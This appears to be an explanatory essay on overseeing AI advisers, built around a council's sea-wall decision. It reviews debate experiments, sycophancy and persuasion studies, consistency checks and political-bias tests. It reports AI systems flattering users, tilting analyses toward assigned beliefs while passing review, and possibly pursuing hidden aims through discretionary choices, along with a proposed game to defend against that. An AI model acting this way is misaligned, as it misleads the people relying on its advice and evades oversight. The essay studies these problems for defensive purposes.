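The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case of each kind. In one, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with $n$ points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Each point forms a subtree with everything below it. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that three points can't give a total of 3, since the minimum is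 5. The judge worked through that example and changed its verdict.

In the other case, a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, but reading the code would have shown that it didn't. The verdict looked careful because the judge had written out a table of checks.

Even judges in the successful pairings may have relied on the critic too much. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think much of the judge's gain in accuracy comes from approving the decisions of a critic with better judgement, which would mean that this part of the gain doesn't come from supervision.

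The same researchers later added mathematics problems, where the gpt-oss pair did benefit from debate: the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer and no speeches, so debate only undid the damage from one-sided advocacy. Rebuttals also added little. On the more capable pairings, a single message from the critic worked as well as a full debate.

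A reader of the results made a more basic objection, that a critic who is free to agree is just giving a second opinion. Debate as Irving and colleagues designed it relies on the debaters competing, and matters most when an AI system may be trying to mislead the judge. For a council that worries more about honest mistakes, a second opinion may have been more useful to test, and it takes only one extra message.

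Another alternative is for the AI systems to settle their disagreement together, step by step, before the judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but did about three points worse for two stronger ones. Those figures come from one pair of models. The likely explanation for the pattern is that strong judges can learn from a conflict that only confuses weak ones.

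Debate can also lead a judge to accept a false choice. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, two AI systems each proposed and defended a solution to a coding problem. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time under debate and 62% under consultancy. In the debates, each system answered the other's objections, and the judge concluded that one of them had to be right. The council could easily make the same mistake in a debate between the higher wall and immediate retreat if restoring the dunes would be better than either.

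### Research that made people more confident

All the human experiments above compared debate with a consultant that argued for an assigned answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used a harder baseline, an AI system that gives its own best answer and is usually right. They knew of no published test with a leading model in which an oversight method had helped people do better than this baseline.

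In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had contributed. But a later reanalysis found that, on questions of general knowledge, the conversations that led to right answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person against 5.6 for wrong answers, and that people did best when they sent no messages.

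This pattern would appear if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. They would beat the model on the questions they knew, without catching any errors they couldn't have caught alone. As models improved, people would beat them on fewer questions, and the advantage would disappear. The evidence for this is indirect, because people may also have talked longer about harder questions. On a second task, about long stories that nobody had time to read, the length of the conversation made no difference.

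In a pilot with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues tested very short debates, with one AI-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have stopped people from doing worse than the model, but did not help them do better than it.

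In the main experiment, 106 people got 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions meant to help them check the answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research.

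The research also made people more confident in the AI system's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. Many participants treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

The AI-written questions may have failed because they were mediocre. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A newer model would probably write better questions. Recchia and colleagues also stress that they did not test full debates, and that experts might resist the bias better than these freelancers did.

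The result still gives the council reason for caution. An official who reads the adviser's recommendation to retreat and then spends an afternoon researching it will find plenty of material on rising seas, and may become more certain without having tested the recommendation. It would help if officials wrote down their own estimate before reading the brief and searched specifically for evidence against its recommendation.

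### What changes when there is no answer key

These experiments could measure accuracy only because the questions had known answers. The COVID-19 claims were controversial but factual. Scientific papers can settle whether surgical masks block more germs than cloth ones, but not whether a town should make people wear them.

The need for an answer key also limits researchers to questions that somebody has found evidence to settle. An honest debater can usually cite that evidence or something close to it, and Rahman and colleagues even gave their debaters sources. The experiments therefore cover the questions on which the honest debater has the strongest evidence to cite. If the council asks what the town would have lost had the wall been higher, both debaters have only indirect evidence.

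Researchers could measure how much this matters by having debaters argue about settled claims with all the relevant papers, then with only the weaker ones, then with none. If judges stay accurate until little evidence is left, debate may well help with questions that nobody has settled. If their accuracy drops sharply as soon as the decisive paper is removed, the published gains are little evidence that debate would help with such questions.

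Elasky and colleagues' explanation for their results suggests a similar limit. They say their critic helped by turning a verdict on a whole program into a small claim that the judge could check, such as the smallest possible total for three points. A critic should be able to help with the many similar claims in the sea-wall brief, including the price of foundations and the stretch of wall that surveyors inspected. But the judge has no small example to work through when deciding how much weight future losses deserve. Elasky and colleagues call it an open question whether their results extend to fuzzier tasks.

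They recommend that, before using a critic, people check on a sample with known answers that it is better than the judge. The council could do this for flood forecasts and construction costs, but it has no such sample for the value weights.

A change of mind is also harder to interpret in a policy debate. When a COVID-19 judge switched answers, Rahman and colleagues could mark the switch as a correction or a mistake. Suppose a resident favours the wall before a debate, because her family has always lived on the seafront, and favours retreat afterwards. She may have learned that the flood risk is higher than she thought, reflected on what she owes her grandchildren, or been swayed by a skilful speaker. Counting votes before and after the debate wouldn't show which of these happened.

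Carro and colleagues came closest to testing transfer. After a debate on one claim, they asked some judges about a different claim on the same topic. For example, judges who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant. Both questions also had known answers, unlike the policy questions considered here.

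There is still good reason to expect debate to help somewhat, because contested policy questions contain many factual claims, and people with different values often disagree about those too. If debate corrected some of their factual errors without changing their values, it would help the council even though nobody could grade the final decision as right or wrong.

### An experiment with judges who disagree

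Researchers could test for that benefit without deciding whose values are right. They could start with a simulated town, a computer model with its own tides, storms and house prices. They could run the same fifty years of storms twice, once with the higher wall and once with retreat, and see what each choice costs. In the simulation, they can observe both sides of the comparison that Holland called unobservable.

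They would then recruit people with opposed values, such as those who think a council's first duty is to its present residents and those who think it owes future residents just as much. They would randomly assign each person to a debate, an open consultant, or a written brief that takes equally long to read. Before and after, everyone would choose an option and estimate the same facts, such as the yearly chance of a flood and the losses behind a higher wall. Everyone would also answer a question about values alone, which is how large a loss that is certain to happen in fifty years must be before the council should spend £1 million today to prevent it.

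Suppose Ann answers £2 million and Ben answers £10 million. If $L$ is the answer in millions of pounds, the implied discount rate $r$ satisfies

$$(1+r)^{50} = L,$$

which gives about 1.4% for Ann and 4.7% for Ben. If these figures describe their values accurately, they should predict how Ann and Ben choose in a new case. Offered a scheme that costs £1 million now and prevents a £5 million loss in fifty years, Ann should accept it and Ben should refuse. The researchers could count how often such predictions come true before and after the debate. A higher count would mean that people had learned to state their differences more exactly.

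| Result after the debate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Factual estimates converge on the simulation's figures, while values stay apart and predict choices better | Debate has separated the factual dispute from the dispute about values |
| Factual estimates converge on the wrong figures | The debaters have misled both sides |
| Factual estimates hardly change, but more people choose the same option | Something other than the facts has moved them |
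| Values converge | People have either reflected or given way to pressure; asking again a month later may help tell which |

The written brief is an important comparison because people might come to agree on the facts just by reading some. Debate would be worth the extra effort only if it brought people closer to the right figures than the brief did, or helped them state their values more exactly.

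Such an experiment would have to be large. To detect a five-point difference in accuracy between two groups that are right about 65% of the time, researchers need roughly 1,400 independent judgements from each group. To detect a five-point difference in how much debate helps two kinds of judge, they need about four times as many judgements in total. This is probably why Rahman and colleagues could not establish whether debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics.

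A simulated town also leaves out the prospect of losing a home and any risks its designers didn't think of. Researchers could repeat the experiment with residents who face a real decision about their coast. They would no longer know what the rejected option would have cost, but they could still check estimates of construction costs and past floods. They could also find out whether people with something to lose respond to debate in the same way.

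## How can accurate advice still tilt a decision?

Debate and fact-checking target false or badly supported statements. But an adviser can decide a matter without saying anything false, through choices left to its discretion, such as the discount rate.

Suppose a port near the coastal town is considering a bigger sea wall. It would cost £100 million now and prevent £5 million of flood damage a year for 60 years. At a discount rate of $r$, its net present value (the benefits minus the cost, in today's money) is, in millions of pounds,

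$$-100+\sum_{t=1}^{60}\frac{5}{(1+r)^t}=-100+5\times\frac{1-(1+r)^{-60}}{r}.$$

At 1.5% the wall is worth about £97 million more than it costs, and at 5% it is worth about £5 million less. The result changes from a net benefit to a net loss at roughly 4.7%, although the engineers' figures are the same throughout.

Both rates have defenders. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which British officials follow, sets the rate at 3.5%, falling to 3.0% after 30 years. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend 3.0% and then 2.5% for ordinary projects. They would allow 1.5% and then 1.0% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which pay off most when the economy is collapsing. In the United States, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the Biden administration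 replaced the 3% and 7% rates used to judge regulations with a single rate of 2%, and the Trump administration restored the old pair. The table applies these rates to the port's wall.

| Official or proposed rate | Net present value (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Britain, guidance of February 2026 | +27 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | +41 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | +103 |
| United States, 2023 | +74 |
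| United States, restored in 2025 | +38 at 3%, −30 at 7% |

The British rate comes from an equation called the Ramsey rule:

$$r=\delta+\mu g+L.$$

Here $g$ is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and $\mu$ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. $L$ is an allowance for the risk of catastrophe, and $\delta$ is how much we discount wellbeing just because it comes later. The Treasury's values give $0.5+1\times2+1=3.5\%$. We can later check a growth forecast against actual growth, but $\delta$ is largely a judgement about fairness.

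### The other free choices

The list of options can matter as much as the discount rate. Suppose restored dunes would cost £20 million and prevent £3 million of damage a year. At Freeman and Groom's ordinary rates, the dunes are worth £65 million and the wall £41 million. The wall looks like the best option only if the adviser leaves out the dunes and compares it with doing nothing.

The time horizon can also reverse the answer. Over 30 years at 3%, the wall loses £2 million. An adviser could defend a 30-year horizon because later floods are hard to predict, or a 60-year horizon because the wall will still be standing.

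An analyst must also choose whose losses to count. The wall might cut off sand that now protects the next village, and the port's accounts would leave that damage out. National governments face the same choice. The American guidance of 2023 explained when agencies could count effects on the rest of the world, according to the Sabin Center's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. An analyst may also give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. With the exponent of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend for this purpose, a pound lost by a household on half the average income would count as $2^{1.25}$ pounds, or about £2.38.

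An adviser can tilt a decision through order and emphasis without changing any numbers. A brief can open with photographs of flooded kitchens and give the £100 million bill on page 30, or do the reverse. Sensitivity auditing can reveal many of these choices, but it doesn't explain why an adviser's choices keep favouring the same side. An AI adviser may have picked up a habit in training or learned to please people, or it may be pursuing a hidden aim.

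### Habits absorbed in training

A model trained on thousands of reports that use 3.5% may use 3.5% itself, without any tendency to favour or oppose walls. The slight lean in AI models' votes on economic policy could arise in the same way.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced another habit, deferring to authority, through the stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it on examples of good answers, and often on preferences between answers. Yao and colleagues gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence claiming that a particular answer was right. Models trained only to predict text already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's.

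They also measured how far a claim moved a model that kept its answer. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%. Its lead is $\ln(0.8/0.1)\approx2.1$. If the claim changes the probabilities to 50% and 40%, the lead falls to $\ln(0.5/0.4)\approx0.2$. The model still gives the same answer, but its lead has shrunk by about nine-tenths. So if an official adds the mayor's opinion to a prompt and the recommendation stays the same, the opinion may still have influenced the model.

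### Learning to please

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Cheng (2026) reports that when people asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed their actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Models endorsed even harmful conduct 47% of the time when prompts described it (Stanford University, 2026). Discussing a real conflict with a sycophantic model made people more certain that they were right and more eager to use the model again. If officials react the same way, they will tend to keep using models that agree with them.

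The usual explanation is training on human approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a proof that training on human approval increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

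That condition may not always hold. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small, so commercial systems may differ.

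Yao and colleagues found one kind of sycophancy that seems to begin after the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, models with only this first stage mostly kept their answer, while every version with further training dropped it more often. Yang and colleagues found that even models with only the first stage often gave way, but the later objections in their study included reasons and citations. Either way, a developer who changes only the preference training probably won't remove the problem.

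AI models may agree with users on political questions without being asked to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten topics and found that the models' stances shifted with the user's terminology, premises and stated ideology. Two councillors on opposite sides of the sea-wall dispute could therefore receive different briefs from the same adviser.

Those briefs might both pass review. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the data from the many-analysts study of immigration and welfare. They instructed some agents to believe that immigration strengthens support for welfare, others to believe the opposite, and all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

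In the first round, the anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents got nearly identical results. Then they began to treat the same evidence differently. Given similar negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent took them as a consistent finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and adjusted for those differences. The gap between the groups grew with each round and again when the agents chose what to report. It appeared even when the researchers had scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

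Across this question and three others, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. Most of the human reviewers also passed 31 of the 40 reports they checked, though they saw summaries of the methods rather than the full work. An overseer who reads only the final brief could easily miss this kind of tilt.

When Bertran and colleagues described a hypothesis to their AI analysts as plausible or implausible, the analysts' conclusions shifted only modestly compared with when they were told to look for support. Miao and colleagues may have found a stronger effect from stated beliefs because they required every agent to try 100 models before choosing one, which gave a belief many chances to influence the result.

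### What makes AI advice persuasive

Developers can also train a model to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The study covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

The most persuasive prompt told the model to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selecting the reply that another model predicted would be most convincing made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

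The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal and works equally for both sides, a brief with 20 true claims for the wall and five against it would favour the wall by about 4.5 points, and fact-checking every sentence would not remove that advantage.

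Later work supports the idea that the number of claims matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that it accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert persuaders and predicted which humans persuaded best. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of asking for facts varies by model.

A field experiment gives a more reassuring result for everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. After eight weeks it had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The subject rarely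 came up with the quiet version, and 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned it.

An official who asks for a brief on a sea wall has already given the AI a chance to influence them. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is therefore closer to the council's situation. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced account or quietly favoured social media. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

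Warnings may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that AI systems can present information selectively. But a warning can also reduce trust in good advice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model tried to correct people's misconceptions. Those who had heard that it was politically biased found it less persuasive and also trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general.

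### A defence against hidden aims

An adviser with a hidden aim would be more worrying than one with a habit, because its choices could work together toward that aim. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute, deals with tasks that have many acceptable answers. A system could score almost as well as possible on every task and still choose among those answers to serve some other goal. The proposal's example is research advice that is sound in what it includes but consistently leaves out problems the researchers have overlooked.

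The proposed defence is to train the system to spread its choices across good answers, so that they can't all serve the same goal. Rewarding variety directly is inefficient, because much of the variety would be in things that don't matter, such as the names of variables in a program. The Institute's researchers suggest a game instead:

1. Bob picks a test that labels some answers "evil" and hides it from Alice.
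2. Alice answers the question.
3. If the test doesn't label her answer evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that his test doesn't label evil.

Suppose Alice always uses the lowest defensible discount rate. Bob can pick a test that labels any rate below 2% as evil, then write an equally good brief using 3%. Alice can avoid losing this way only by varying her rate. With unlimited computing power, she would choose every high-scoring answer equally often. If each harmful answer has a harmless counterpart that scores about as well, at least half of her answers would be harmless.

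A commenter objected that the game could make a good adviser worse. Bob's labels don't have to match real harm, so he could reverse a test by labeling the harmless answers evil. An Alice who had always been harmless would then have a reason to give harmful answers about half the time.

The reply was that only a tiny share of the tests Bob could choose relate to safety. If Alice were harmless, he would usually do better with a narrow test unrelated to harm, such as whether her answer draws on a particular paper. If she had a hidden aim, he would choose tests that caught it, and she would struggle to serve that aim across many questions. The reply included the concession that making harmful answers rare, and not just uncoordinated, would take a very strong assumption that probably fails for flaws hidden in computer code. The game is therefore a poor defence where one bad answer could be disastrous.

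The commenter wanted instead to penalise a system for departing from what a careful person would have done. The Institute's side replied that this needs a steady supply of capable people and becomes a bottleneck once the system is better than they are. No experiment has settled this. One suggested test would train a model to write insecure code, then check whether playing the game brought its error rate back to normal.

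Even if the game worked, it would suit some of the council's choices better than others. It's fine for an adviser to pick at random between two equally good ways of drawing a flood map. But whether a neighbourhood gets a flood wall shouldn't depend on a randomly chosen discount rate, so the council has to take the choice of rate away from the adviser.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Before it sees any results, the council can choose the discount rate, the options, the time horizon and the people whose losses count. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team in a study of football referees, the analysts' estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

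Freeman and Groom want the British government to set discount rates more strictly, with one rate for each combination of risk and duration and no testing of alternatives. They argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. Fixing the rate would stop an adviser from choosing a convenient one and a minister from picking the convenient end of a range. For projects that affect several generations, they also recommend showing undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

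Setting a fixed discount rate doesn't make it neutral. Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* reports complaints that the British rate "unfairly undermines" schemes with distant benefits. In the United States, Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft of the 2023 guidance on regulation, notes that the government rescinded the final version in January 2025. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) then revoked the 2023 discounting rules for federal programmes and restored those of 1992. A change of president could thus have turned a good investment into a bad one without any change in the risk from the sea, though voters can at least find out who chose the rate.

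Even if the council fixes the discount rate, the choice of benefit estimates can still tilt the result. Freeman and Groom point out that any change to the discount rate can be matched by an equivalent change to the benefits. At a constant 3.5%, the port's wall is worth about £25 million if it prevents £5 million of damage every year. If that damage grows by 2% a year, the wall is worth about £95 million, almost the same as at 1.5% without growth. The council therefore needs to fix the growth assumption too, or at least require evidence for it.

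### Reporting every defensible answer

If the council can't agree on a choice beforehand, it can ask for the result under each defensible option. For the port's discount rate, it needs only the break-even figure of about 4.7%.

Someone still has to decide which discount rates are defensible. Freeman and Groom give plausible ranges for each part of their version of the Ramsey rule, which together allow risk-free rates from 0% to about 3.1%. Adding their 1% for the risk of an ordinary project gives 1% to 4.1%, and the wall is worth building at every rate in that range. If the range is extended to include the American 7%, that is no longer true. The council or an outside body should set the range, because an adviser that sets it can still tilt the result.

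When an analysis involves many free choices, a computer has to try the combinations. Miao and colleagues did this for the immigration question at a cost of about $100, using some agents with opposing beliefs and some neutral agents. Of the 4,392 analyses that remained after review, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error in a single analysis.

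They then proposed a score, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have defended. If $T$ is the result of a defensible analysis drawn at random and $t_0$ is the reported one,

$$m=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\}.$$

Suppose 1,000 defensible analyses of the wall exist and only 20 are at least as favourable as the adviser's. The adviser's m-value is twice that share, $m=2\times0.02=0.04$, and the council should ask why the adviser chose that analysis. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05. Among the statistically significant analyses, 40% did, which suggests that researchers had reported selectively.

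A low m-value is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the advice is wrong. If most analysts use a 3% discount rate, a brief that uses 1% out of concern for future residents will look extreme, but an ethical view can be right even if few analysts hold it. The score also depends on which agents and prompts produced the comparison set. Rebuilding the set with another developer's model gave very similar rankings, though the two models' outputs could have the same gaps.

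### Looking for a common lean

An overseer can learn little from one brief that uses a low discount rate and a long horizon, because both choices may be reasonable. A ministry that receives briefs about many towns from the same adviser can check whether the adviser's choices keep favouring the same kind of option.

An overseer could rank each brief's result among the defensible analyses of that town, from 0 for the least favourable to building to 1 for the most. The ranks of typical briefs would spread evenly and average 0.5. With 25 independent briefs, the standard error of that average is about $0.29/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.058. An average of 0.65 would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in a hundred times, so the average could reveal a tilt even if no single brief looked odd.

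The comparison analyses must come from a source other than the adviser. If the adviser also generates them, any lean in its briefs will shift the whole comparison range too, and the briefs will look typical. Analyses from human analysts or another developer's model would make the lean easier to see.

The direction of the lean is a clue to its cause. If the briefs favour whichever option the client already wants, building or retreat, the adviser is probably trying to please. A lean that stays the same whoever asks could be a habit or a hidden aim, and the ministry can't tell which from the ranks alone. In either case, the ministry can fix the choices that produce the lean, but if it suspects a hidden aim, it also has to worry about choices it hasn't thought to check.

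## Which tests work without an answer key?

Ranking an adviser's briefs among other defensible analyses can reveal a lean even when nobody knows the right recommendation. Several other tests also need no answer key. They compare the adviser's answers with one another, with the answers of people or other models, or with later events.

### Do the answers fit together?

Suppose the adviser tells the town's council that the chance of a flood is 1% a year and will stay the same for a decade. Elsewhere in the brief, it gives a 25% chance of at least one flood in the next ten years. If years are independent, the yearly figure implies a chance of $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. At least one of the two statements must be wrong, though the council can't tell which.

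*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general procedure. Testers write questions whose true answers must have a known relationship, ask the model each one separately, and look for answers that break the relationship. Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. The chances that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%. A forecast of how many people will have climbed Everest by 2036 shouldn't be lower than the forecast for 2032. Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, $P(A\mid B)P(B)=P(B\mid A)P(A)$.

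GPT-4 badly broke Bayes' rule in 59% of tests and each of the simpler rules in 11% to 16%. Checking for consistency also works for decisions whose correctness people dispute. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 denied a suspect bail but granted it when testers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Those decisions are inconsistent however strict bail should be. Similarly, if an adviser gives future residents nearly full weight in the sea-wall brief but very little in a brief on a new bypass, the council needs an explanation, whichever weight is right.

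Later models still give different advice when the wording changes. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each worded in different ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation moved between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32% of comparisons, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.6%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain under the positive wording and said no under the negative one. In a smaller test, converting every probability to one standard form cut the changes from 34% to 7%, so a council can avoid much of this problem by always stating the odds in the same form.

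Consistency checks would be more useful if they also indicated accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten such checks on a range of AI forecasters in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, then compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy on events that had since happened. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less were generally more accurate. Inconsistency on the conditional probability check had correlations of 0.69 to 0.92 with forecasting error, but inconsistency on the check for opposites had a slightly negative correlation on one set of questions. Part of the pattern arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

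Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, accuracy did not reliably improve. Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), using a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They generated related questions for each forecast and trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning and reconcile the answers. The table compares this method with others. The Brier score measures forecasting error, so a negative change is an improvement.

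| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among probabilities that should sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Averaging ten runs left more than half of the violations, but it improved accuracy more than either method that removed them all. The trained model's gain also shrank to 2.7% when it was not given the forecaster's reasoning. A council that finds two clashing answers should therefore examine the assumptions behind each instead of taking the midpoint.

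Fixing one kind of contradiction can make another worse. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Serious contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 11% to 3%, but those between its answers to reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a small model trained to forecast did better on most checks but became less consistent on opposite questions. An overseer should therefore keep writing new checks.

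Consistency checks miss any error that all the answers share. A model that answers "50%" to every question passes several of these checks. If an AI adviser relies throughout on a sheltered harbour gauge that understates water levels on the open coast, its estimates of flood damage, insurance losses and evacuation costs may agree perfectly even though all of them are too low.

### Would the other side get the same treatment?

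Even-handedness tests check whether a model treats political sides consistently. The tester writes pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour, and a grader compares the responses. The council could ask for the best case for the wall and the best case for retreat, then check whether one is longer, better sourced or more hedged.

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. It measures how well a model engages with each side, whether it mentions opposing views and how often it refuses to answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). A model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 models scored 95% and 96%. The company has acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

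OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without good reason

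On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, as the grader, so an outside grader would make the results more convincing.

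Other tests swap country names instead of political sides. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, gave models 400 crisis scenarios and varied the countries involved. Two older models recommended escalation more readily to France and Britain than to the other countries shown. *Poli-Bias* (2026) paired legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one country in 22% and 14% of pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8%.

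The form of the test affects the result. *Framing the Narrative* found that models' stances follow the user's terminology, and that this effect was roughly two-thirds larger when models picked from listed answers than when they wrote freely. The pattern was similar in Australia, Britain and the United States. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that models' neutrality also changes with the language of the prompt. A good score on American multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will write a brief for a bilingual council in Wales.

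A more serious problem is that arguing both sides on request differs from giving neutral advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models on questions that included 50 about public policy. When users asked for advocacy, every model argued either side almost equally well, whatever its own position. When users wanted help with a real decision, the models gave less weight to the user's stated preference, and their own opinions had more influence. An adviser can be right to resist a client's preference, but a council that had seen only the advocacy scores would not expect the model's own opinion to affect its advice.

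People on each side can also judge whether the adviser understands them. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", the economist Bryan Caplan's name for describing a view so well that its supporters recognise it as their own. The council could show 40 supporters of the wall two short statements of their position, one by a neighbour and one by the adviser, and ask which one the neighbour wrote. Between 14 and 26 correct picks would be consistent with guessing. The supporters could also mark anything in the adviser's version that they wouldn't sign.

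Asking people who hold a view to judge the adviser's description of it would catch an adviser that caricatures those it disagrees with. It would not show how the adviser weighs the view after describing it, and future residents can't serve as judges. Another test is to ask users how slanted a model seems. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in popular models, and many models became more neutral and more trusted after a small change to their instructions. This test is useful to a council that needs residents' trust, but people can perceive a slant in an accurate statement they dislike.

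Equal treatment is also the wrong goal when the evidence is unequal. If nine surveys find the sea wall's foundations sound and one finds them cracked, a brief that gives each view half a page misleads the council. The tester's choice of sides matters too, since an adviser could treat the wall and retreat fairly but ignore the dunes as a third option.

### When do two models make better evidence than one?

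A second model may help detect an error that the first model makes with high confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave one model's answer to another and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. In their example, the first model's answer wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns that year a low probability.

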